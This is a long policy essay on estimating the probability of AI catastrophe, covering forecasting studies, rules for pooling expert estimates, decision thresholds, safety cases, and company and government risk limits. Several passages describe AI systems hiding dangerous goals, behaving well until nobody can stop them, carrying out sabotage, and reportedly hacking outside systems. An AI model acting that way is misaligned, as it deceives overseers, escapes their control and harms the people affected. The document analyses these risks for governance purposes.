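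The dates reflected different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

Defining catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, also widened the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. One sceptic said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such an event should get the same policy response.

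The study had 22 handpicked participants, so it can't show how common either view is. It is better evidence that a few dozen hours of good-faith argument don't settle the question, and that waiting until 2030 probably won't either.

### Changing the question

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the answers from experts and superforecasters. The researchers then surveyed the same group again, giving them a list of example probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

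The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, equivalent to a drop from 164 million expected deaths among today's population to about 270.

Neither number is very reliable. The new question both changed the format and supplied examples, so either could have caused the drop. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" rather than a particular number. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

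Examples can also make people's estimates more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the chance of being killed by lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000.

By the time of that interview in 2024, nobody had tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters. They think about probabilities more often than the public does, and many had settled views on AI, so the wording probably affects them less, but the effect would have to be enormously smaller not to matter. Wording can change experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two questions are logically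 equivalent, but the researchers' answers differed every time.

### The record on AI progress

Forecasters do have a record on how fast AI improves, and for the past few years their forecasts have mostly been too low. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On the 38 short-term questions in the tournament that had answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress.

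Todd counts himself among those who underestimated the speed of AI progress. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the very hard mathematics problems in a test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and by September it had solved 94%. He found that the most reliable method was to take what company leaders said would happen in six months and expect it in six to 18 months. Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Among the benchmarks it covered, forecasters greatly underestimated the result only on a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points.

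In Carlsmith's chain, the forecasters' underestimates bear most directly on the first step, whether such systems become possible and affordable. Raising that step from 65% to 95% raises the estimated probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 7.5%. If faster progress also leaves less time to make the systems safe, and the third step rises from 40% to 60%, the estimate becomes 11%. The underestimates are therefore a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, but most of the chain concerns how AI systems will behave and how people will respond, and success at mathematics problems is weak evidence about either.

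The same mistakes count more heavily against the sceptics of 2023. They already expected very capable AI by 2100, so its arrival wouldn't refute them. But their scepticism also relied on the world changing slowly, and AI has changed quickly.

Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, the tournament's organisers also checked how well participants could predict one another's answers. They reasoned that someone who understands the other side's arguments should be able to guess its numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 32%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also report, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), that people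 who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

This is weak evidence for the lower estimates. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose estimate is close to the group's will guess the group's answer well without understanding anybody's arguments. Most participants gave low estimates, so those with low estimates had an advantage in guessing the group's answer.

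### Who gives the estimates

The experts in the 2022 tournament were far from a random sample. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's report, as quoted by a commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated preventing human extinction as a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 2023 project had a similar problem because its funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, recommended some of the concerned participants.

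Narayanan and Kapoor think selection bias pushes most published estimates up. People go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and someone who believes that can easily believe it might end the world. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. They suspect a weaker selection bias among forecasters, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

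Selection can also bias estimates downward. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work at a company that builds it, or may resign, as Coxon did. The people who remain, and who answer surveys as industry experts, will on average be less worried than those who left. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them out of their essay because they think the people asking for restrictions should have to defend their numbers.

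Companies also have financial incentives both to play up the danger and to play it down. A company selling shares gains if investors think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but loses if regulators think so too. Shendruk adds that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as scams that use fake videos of politicians. That is a fair point about public attention, but whether a warning benefits somebody doesn't affect whether it is true. Her article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which more than doubles the yearly risk he described.

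Readers can't correct for all these biases, because nobody knows their size, but they can ask for the reasoning behind a number. They have to accept or reject Hubinger's bare 10% whole, whereas if they find Carlsmith too pessimistic about safety research, they can halve his 40%, keep his other numbers, and get 2.6%.

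## How can a threshold be applied when estimates disagree?

A regulator who has read everyone's reasons still has several numbers and one decision to make. Suppose a government has promised to stop AI development if the risk of catastrophe over the next decade exceeds 10%. The four experts it trusts equally say 0.5%, 5%, 10% and 50%. (The figures are invented, but real estimates are at least as scattered.)

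The average of the four is 16.4%, which crosses the line. The median, halfway between the two middle estimates, is 7.5%, which doesn't. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They turn each probability into odds, multiply the four odds together, take the fourth root and turn the result back into a probability:

(0.00503 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/4) = 0.0736

0.0736 / 1.0736 = 6.9%.

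Nobody has changed their mind, but development stops if the government uses the average and continues if it uses either of the others.

### Combining the estimates

The next table changes one expert's estimate at a time.

| Estimates | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 16.4% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.005%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 16.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.5%, 5%, 10%, 90% | 26.4% | 7.5% | 11.3% |

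When the most optimistic expert's estimate falls to a hundredth of its value, the average hardly changes and the geometric mean drops by two-thirds. The median is the same in every row.

The right way to combine estimates depends on why the experts disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each common method gives exactly the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the estimates describe alternative cases and nobody knows which case applies. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

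AI experts are in much the same position if they hold rival theories and one of those theories is roughly right, which seems to be the case. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists said on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that they differ mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over morals.

Averaging also suits decisions about expected harm, which is proportional to probability. If the catastrophe is extinction, the four estimates imply 41 million, 410 million, 820 million and 4.1 billion expected deaths. The average of these is 1.3 billion, the same as the expected deaths at the average risk of 16.4%. Using the median risk instead would give 615 million.

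The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds a mathematical objection to using the geometric mean of odds. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The average gives each event a probability of one third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each 32.5%, so the probabilities sum to 97.4% instead of 100%.

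Defenders of the geometric mean reply that averaging wastes information. Someone who says 1 in 20,000 may know something the others don't, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts it as an advantage that the geometric mean gives weight to such low probabilities. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of estimates of 0.1% and 50%, which the method combines to about 3%, while averaging gives 25%. Commenters on the forum post also report that medians and averaged log odds (which amount to the geometric mean) were more accurate than plain averages on the forecasting site Metaculus. But that comparison used questions that had since been answered, and a very low estimate of AI catastrophe could just as easily come from a flawed argument, as Ord and colleagues warned about colliders.

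None of these methods works if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 10%, study different things, and both end up at 25%. Each has found evidence that triples the odds, so their combined estimate should be 50%, higher than either person's own. If they had both started at 50% and come down to 25%, the combined estimate would be 10%.

For similar reasons, some forecasters push a combined estimate further from 50%, and Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Squaring the combined odds in the example would turn 6.9% into 0.5%. Such an adjustment is hard to justify for AI because the experts have mostly read the same papers.

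The average is the best default for a limit on expected harm, but it is sensitive to extreme estimates. The expert at 50% contributes 12.5 of the 16.4 points, and if that person had said 20%, the average would be 8.9% and development would continue. The choice of experts may therefore matter more than the formula. Engineers face the same problem when estimating earthquake hazard. Comments in DOE (1992), a US Department of Energy standard, supported using medians because they are more stable than means, but with a correction factor to make up for the difference.

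### Acting on the whole range

A single figure does not show how much the experts disagree. Under imprecise probability, a person's belief is a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion. The committee's view in the example is therefore "0.5% to 50%".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the appeal with a tennis example. A gambler knows that the players in one match are evenly matched, and knows nothing about the players in another. She gives each player a 50% chance in both matches, but it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first match.

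A range can be too wide to be useful. Someone who puts the risk anywhere from 0% to 100% will keep that range whatever the evidence, because evidence can't change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. A range of 0.5–50%, by contrast, would shift to about 5–91% after a test result ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe.

The government still has to compare the range with its 10% line, and there are several ways to do it.

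| Rule | Figure compared with 10% | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the highest estimate | 50% | Stop |
| Use the lowest estimate | 0.5% | Continue |
| Mix them, with a quarter of the weight on the highest | 12.9% | Stop |
| Mix the median with the highest, with a tenth of the weight on the highest | 11.8% | Stop |

Using the highest estimate is less extreme than maximin, which ignores probabilities altogether, but the standard objection is still that it is too pessimistic. It lets a single panel member force a halt. If Yampolskiy joined the panel, for example, his estimate of 99.99% would exceed almost any limit.

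The rule can also go wrong when a government judges measures one at a time. Suppose either misuse or loss of control will cause a disaster, but not both, and nobody has any idea which. A programme against each danger costs 10 and saves 25 if that danger is the real one. On the most pessimistic estimate, each programme loses 10, so the government rejects both. Together they would have cost 20 and saved 25 for certain. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue against imprecise probabilities in general. He later acknowledged that some decision rules avoid the mistake, though critics have found that those rules produce odd results in other cases.

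Using the lowest estimate has the opposite fault, since a company needs only one respectable optimist to stay below the threshold. A weighted average of the lowest and highest estimates crosses the 10% line if the highest gets a weight above 19%, and no evidence shows whether 15% or 25% is the right weight. The average also ignores everyone in between, so a panel with three experts at 0.5% and one at 50% would get the same answer as this one. Replacing the lowest estimate with the median avoids that problem, but then a 6% weight on the highest estimate is enough to stop development.

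A government could instead exclude estimates that don't meet some standard of reliability. If it excluded the 50% estimate, the highest remaining estimate would be exactly 10%. People would then argue about who should decide which experts are reliable.

A government needs a rule for combining the experts' estimates only if its limit falls within their range. Every expert on the panel puts the risk above 0.1%, so a government with that limit wouldn't need one.

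### The burden of proof

The wording of a law can determine whether the lowest or the highest estimate decides the outcome. If showing something means convincing all four experts, "stop if the risk is shown to exceed 1%" permits development, because one of them says 0.5%. "Stop unless the risk is shown to be below 1%" forbids it, because the other three say 5% or more.

If agreement among three of the four experts is enough proof, development stops under both wordings, because three of them put the risk above 1%. A law that assigns the burden of proof is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how much proof is enough.

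The burden of proof also determines who must gather the evidence. Under "stop if", regulators or critics must find evidence of danger, although the company holds the models and test results and may benefit from not looking too hard. Under "stop unless", ignorance counts against the company. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes this arrangement, requiring developers to show that their risks are below limits set by a regulator. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) states that if the developers can't make their case, the project goes no further, even if the only obstacle is that nobody yet understands AI well enough to make one.

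The usual form for such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments by what they rely on:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** it could, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could get past the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as intended.
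- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it safe.

As their models improve, developers can no longer make the first argument, and the later ones are harder to test. *Affirmative safety* would also count evidence about the organisation, such as its security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) breaks the claim that misuse stays below a threshold into smaller, testable claims. Much can depend on one of its assumptions, that the developer can notice a growing risk and fix it within a month. The paper acknowledges that the one-month figure is arbitrary.

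A system that doesn't exist yet can't be tested directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how evidence changes as uncertainty grows, from measurements of the system itself, to experiments on similar systems and the record of comparable changes, and finally to purely theoretical arguments. Today, a case that superintelligence carries less than a 1% risk would rest mostly on theory. It might never convince the expert who puts the risk at 50%, and "stop unless" would then amount to a permanent ban. There is also a danger of accepting a flawed case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are so difficult to write well and to review.

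It is still better to put the burden of proof on developers, because they have most of the evidence, and a rule that stops them only if danger is shown gives them a reason not to collect more. But the law should define what would meet that burden, and anyone who proposes a halt should have to address the dangers of halting.

### False alarms and missed catastrophes

Nothing so far explains why the line should be at 10% and not at 1%. One way to choose it is to compare the two mistakes a government could make. A false alarm stops AI that would have been safe, and people lose its benefits. A miss allows AI that causes a catastrophe. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss and *p* the probability of catastrophe, stopping is better when

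*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Threshold | Combined estimates above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | None |
| 9 | 10% | The average only |
| 99 | 1% | All three |
| 999 | 0.1% | All three |

Choosing between the average, the median and the geometric mean therefore matters only to people who think a miss is between about 5 and 14 times as bad as a false alarm. For anyone who thinks a miss is worse than that, all three methods lead to stopping. In simulations with two estimates, Tammet and colleagues also found that the importance of the method depended on the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the average and the geometric mean always led to the same decisions as multiplying the odds. At 20%, using either of them when the odds should have been multiplied raised avoidable losses by about a tenth.

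Jones's 29% cutoff is a special case of this formula, in which an unnecessary permanent halt would be 0.4 times as bad as extinction. An unnecessary short halt would be far less bad. If it were a fortieth as bad as the permanent one, the threshold would fall to 1%, provided a short halt would still prevent the catastrophe. If it had only a 50% chance of doing so, the threshold would be about 2%.

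### Waiting for a better estimate

Sometimes the best response to disagreement is to find out more. Suppose safe AI would gain us 10 units of value and a catastrophe would lose 90, which puts the threshold at 10%. Suppose also that 60% of dangerous systems fail a new test, as do 10% of safe ones. The next table shows how the result would change each expert's estimate.

| Estimate before the test | If the system passes | If it fails | Does the result matter? |
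|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.9% | No, go ahead either way |
| 5% | 2.3% | 24% | Yes |
| 10% | 4.7% | 40% | Yes |
| 50% | 31% | 86% | No, stop either way |

The test is useless to the most optimistic and the most pessimistic expert, because neither would act differently whatever the result. For someone with the median estimate of 7.5%, going ahead at once is worth an average of 0.925 × 10 − 0.075 × 90 = 2.5 units, while going ahead only if the system passes is worth 5.6. That person should accept any delay that reduces the value by less than 3.1 units. If each year of waiting reduces it by half a unit, the test is worth having as long as it takes no more than six years.

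In that example, going ahead at once looked worthwhile, but waiting was still better. According to *Metis AI* (2026), the economists Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be undone, keeping the choice open has value, which a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

Some information about a technology's dangers comes only from using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about these dangers both by expanding the technology, which it can't reverse, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The paper recommends that a regulator cap how fast the technology can expand and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning or how much it cares about harm to others. The regulator would also have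 no reason to abandon the cap later.

Better evidence can also reduce the loss that safety rules impose on customers. In Gan's scenario, the regulator has to write the rule before knowing how productive safety research is. A rule that allows for the possibility that the research is unproductive leads to a 13% loss for customers. If the regulator knew that the research's productivity matched the scenario's main estimate, a rule with a 4.1% loss would be enough.

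Evidence that arrives after the damage cannot inform the decision. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), a paper about how AI agents should plan, proves that leaving room to change course improves a plan only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes what it should do next. A reactor leak or a failed safety test can meet that condition, but an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it would not. A government that waited for such a system to misbehave would find out too late to use its threshold.

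## How do AI companies and governments set limits now?

AI companies have mostly avoided the problem of combining probabilities by setting limits on their models' abilities. A developer can test whether a model helps a chemistry student make a nerve agent, at least with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, but has no way to test whether it raises the probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 6%.

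Koessler and colleagues compare these capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can calculate this in advance, but it is a poor guide to danger, so it is only useful for identifying models that need closer examination. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations for this purpose, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used 10^26. Capability is a better guide, but it leaves out how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it and how well prepared society is. A risk threshold includes all these factors but requires estimates that Koessler and colleagues call "still highly unreliable".

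In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk limits and ability thresholds together. A company should first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would take a model past that level, and then base its decisions mainly on tests for those abilities. Until risk estimates improve, the risk limit would be one consideration among several. One reason to start from risk is that abilities have no common unit, so a company that sets thresholds by ability alone might accept far more danger from cyberattacks than from pathogens without noticing. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause mass harm and ignored how likely it was to do so.

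### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Five groups attempt one each year, and each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 0.05% a year. With AI it may rise to

0.05% + 0.1% = 0.15%,

which is about 0.03% for each of the five groups. A model may therefore triple a group's chance of success, and no more.

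To turn this into something a laboratory can test, the regulator needs a model of how an attack happens. Koessler and colleagues mention a division into five stages: having the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing enough of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If a group is equally likely to get through each stage, a 0.01% chance overall means about 16% per stage, because 0.16^5 is roughly 0.0001. An AI system would use up the whole allowance if it raised the chance at one stage from 16% to 48%, or at all five from 16% to 20%. A tester who looked at one stage at a time might think the smaller increase harmless.

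The next table keeps the regulator's limit fixed and changes the two guesses about attackers.

| Groups that try each year | Chance each succeeds without AI | Highest chance permitted with AI | How far AI may multiply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3 times |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.012% | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.021% | 21 times |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.12% | 1.2 times |

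Depending on which row is closest to the truth, the same risk limit can permit a model that makes attackers 21 times as likely to succeed, or forbid one that raises their chance of success by a quarter. Nobody outside the intelligence services has much idea which row that is, and the services may not know either.

A model can also exceed the limit without making anyone more competent. If the hope of AI help led 20 groups to try instead of five, the yearly chance of an attack would rise by 0.15 percentage points, from 0.05% to 0.2%, even if the help turned out to be worthless.

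The risk of loss of control is even harder to estimate, because there is no number of attempts to start from. Someone would have to estimate how likely a model is to have acquired dangerous goals, how likely it is to hide them and how likely the safeguards are to fail, and how each probability changes as models become more capable. A company can still set a capability threshold, but it can't claim to have derived it from a tolerable level of risk.

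### What companies have written down

Companies have adopted the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommended, but not the risk limits that were supposed to come first. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored these against 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25% on the group of criteria for stating the largest risk a company will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

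The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The assessors took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The scores cover only companies' written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

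Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What a developer should then be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use one | Individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm |
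| New chemical or biological weapons | It could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same, for well-funded teams |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so heavily that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects | It won't cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress | It is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and even insiders or state-backed teams can't misuse or steal it |

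None of the four thresholds includes a probability. The sabotage threshold comes closest, since it concerns the odds of a global catastrophe. But if a model raised those odds from 1% to 1.5%, readers of the policy couldn't tell whether Anthropic would call the increase substantial.

The right-hand column lists the standards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them if its rivals don't. Until February 2026, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true of a single company's pause, but every other company can make the same argument. If they all do, none will stop, even if each would gladly do so alongside the others.

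GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists several promises that Anthropic makes regardless of what its rivals do, including keeping at least its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and reporting on how it monitors its models for sabotage. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It can end the delay when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

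OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar thresholds. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger. Neither company attaches a probability to its thresholds.

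### Anthropic crosses a threshold

The threshold for automated research matters a great deal for loss of control, because AI that speeds up its own development could acquire other dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined improvement is ninefold. At twice the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold improvement.

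In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The testing organisation METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report from the same month and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. That conclusion rested partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were asked.

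METR published two further assessments on 5 November, after Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might have crossed the early-warning threshold by then. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

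Anthropic reported its own verdict in documents for investors because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how that verdict changed. An amended prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a second amendment, on 10 November, announced that it had. Anthropic based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has already seen.

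Capability was hard to measure in this case, although the main argument for capability thresholds is that capability is easier to measure than risk. METR had far better access than outsiders normally get, but its estimate still ranged from well below the doubling threshold to well above it. Readers can't narrow that range themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

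Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, it must now obtain an outside review of any risk report it redacts heavily, and it must delay further work only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. It also has security and monitoring projects to complete. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version as its current policy.

The threshold also doesn't correspond to any particular probability of catastrophe. METR thought the July models might have crossed it but judged the risk from them to be low. That doesn't contradict Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, since most of the danger he fears would come from later systems. Anthropic assesses whether each model it has, or will soon have, is safe enough, so it could approve every model until it reaches one that isn't.

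### What governments require

The official texts on frontier AI follow the same pattern as the company frameworks.

| Text | Does it contain a probability? | Who sets the limit? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Each company | The company has promised not to develop or deploy the model, but faces no penalty |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | No, though companies may use risk estimates | Each company, supervised by the EU's AI Office | The company must not go ahead until it judges the risk acceptable. Breaking the AI Act itself can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
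| California's SB 53, 2025 | No | Each company | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | No | Each company | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No | Nobody | No legal penalty |

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Koessler and colleagues report that the companies could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk or the safeguards in place. Nearly all chose capabilities. Governments at the summit also said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk, but none has since published a maximum acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe.

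The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must set "systemic risk acceptance criteria". They must sort risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, explain why they consider a given tier acceptable, and leave a margin for error. This is the closest any official text comes to what Koessler and colleagues proposed, because a company has to justify its limit and regulators can ask for a better justification. But two companies could justify very different limits and both comply.

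California's law applies to catastrophic risks, which it defines as "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine of $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue, while the EU's 3% fine would be about eleven days' revenue. Because a company can break California's law by breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic handles its legal duties in California in a separate document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

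New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that went further. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or enormous damage. That would have been a true risk threshold, but without a number, and courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and made the law similar to California's. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

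The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, concerns who checks the safeguards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These layers would help enforce a limit on risk, but the accord doesn't set one. Without a limit, an auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works as the company intended, but has no basis for saying that the remaining risk is too high.

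Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) points out that the accord leaves room for future laws. Basu also reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Mascellino adds that the signatories promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards.

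### Who should set the limit?

Each AI company now chooses its own limit, estimates the risk and decides whether the estimate is low enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. Most companies have described less oversight than this. In the December 2025 evaluation, the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

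AI companies have a large financial conflict of interest even if everyone in them is honest. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points by delaying a model for three months, at a cost of $5 billion in lost profit. The delay would spare its shareholders an expected loss of only $200 million, so on purely financial grounds the company should release the model now. For the United States as a whole, the same reduction in risk is worth $340 billion at the usual value of a statistical life. Executives also care about staying alive and about other people, but they have to weigh those concerns against pressure from investors who want the $5 billion.

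Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, this is a failure one would expect when the people who pay for a delay also decide whether it is necessary. Anthropic, by contrast, made its announcement in November even though METR's range would have allowed it to say that it had not met the threshold. But the announcement did the company little harm, since no pause followed automatically and investors may have taken it as good news about the company's progress. It therefore doesn't show how Anthropic would handle a finding that forced it to stop.

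Outside reviewers make self-assessment more honest. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice, and Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic still picks the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and in METR's case it could decide which evidence the public saw. If a regulator appointed the reviewers and read their full reports, that would remove most of the problem without revealing secrets to competitors.

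*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully people build AI. He considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, but says his company, Anthropic, would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what probability of disaster would convince him. Anthropic might also gain from rules that bind its rivals, which is a reason to examine the proposals closely but not to dismiss them.

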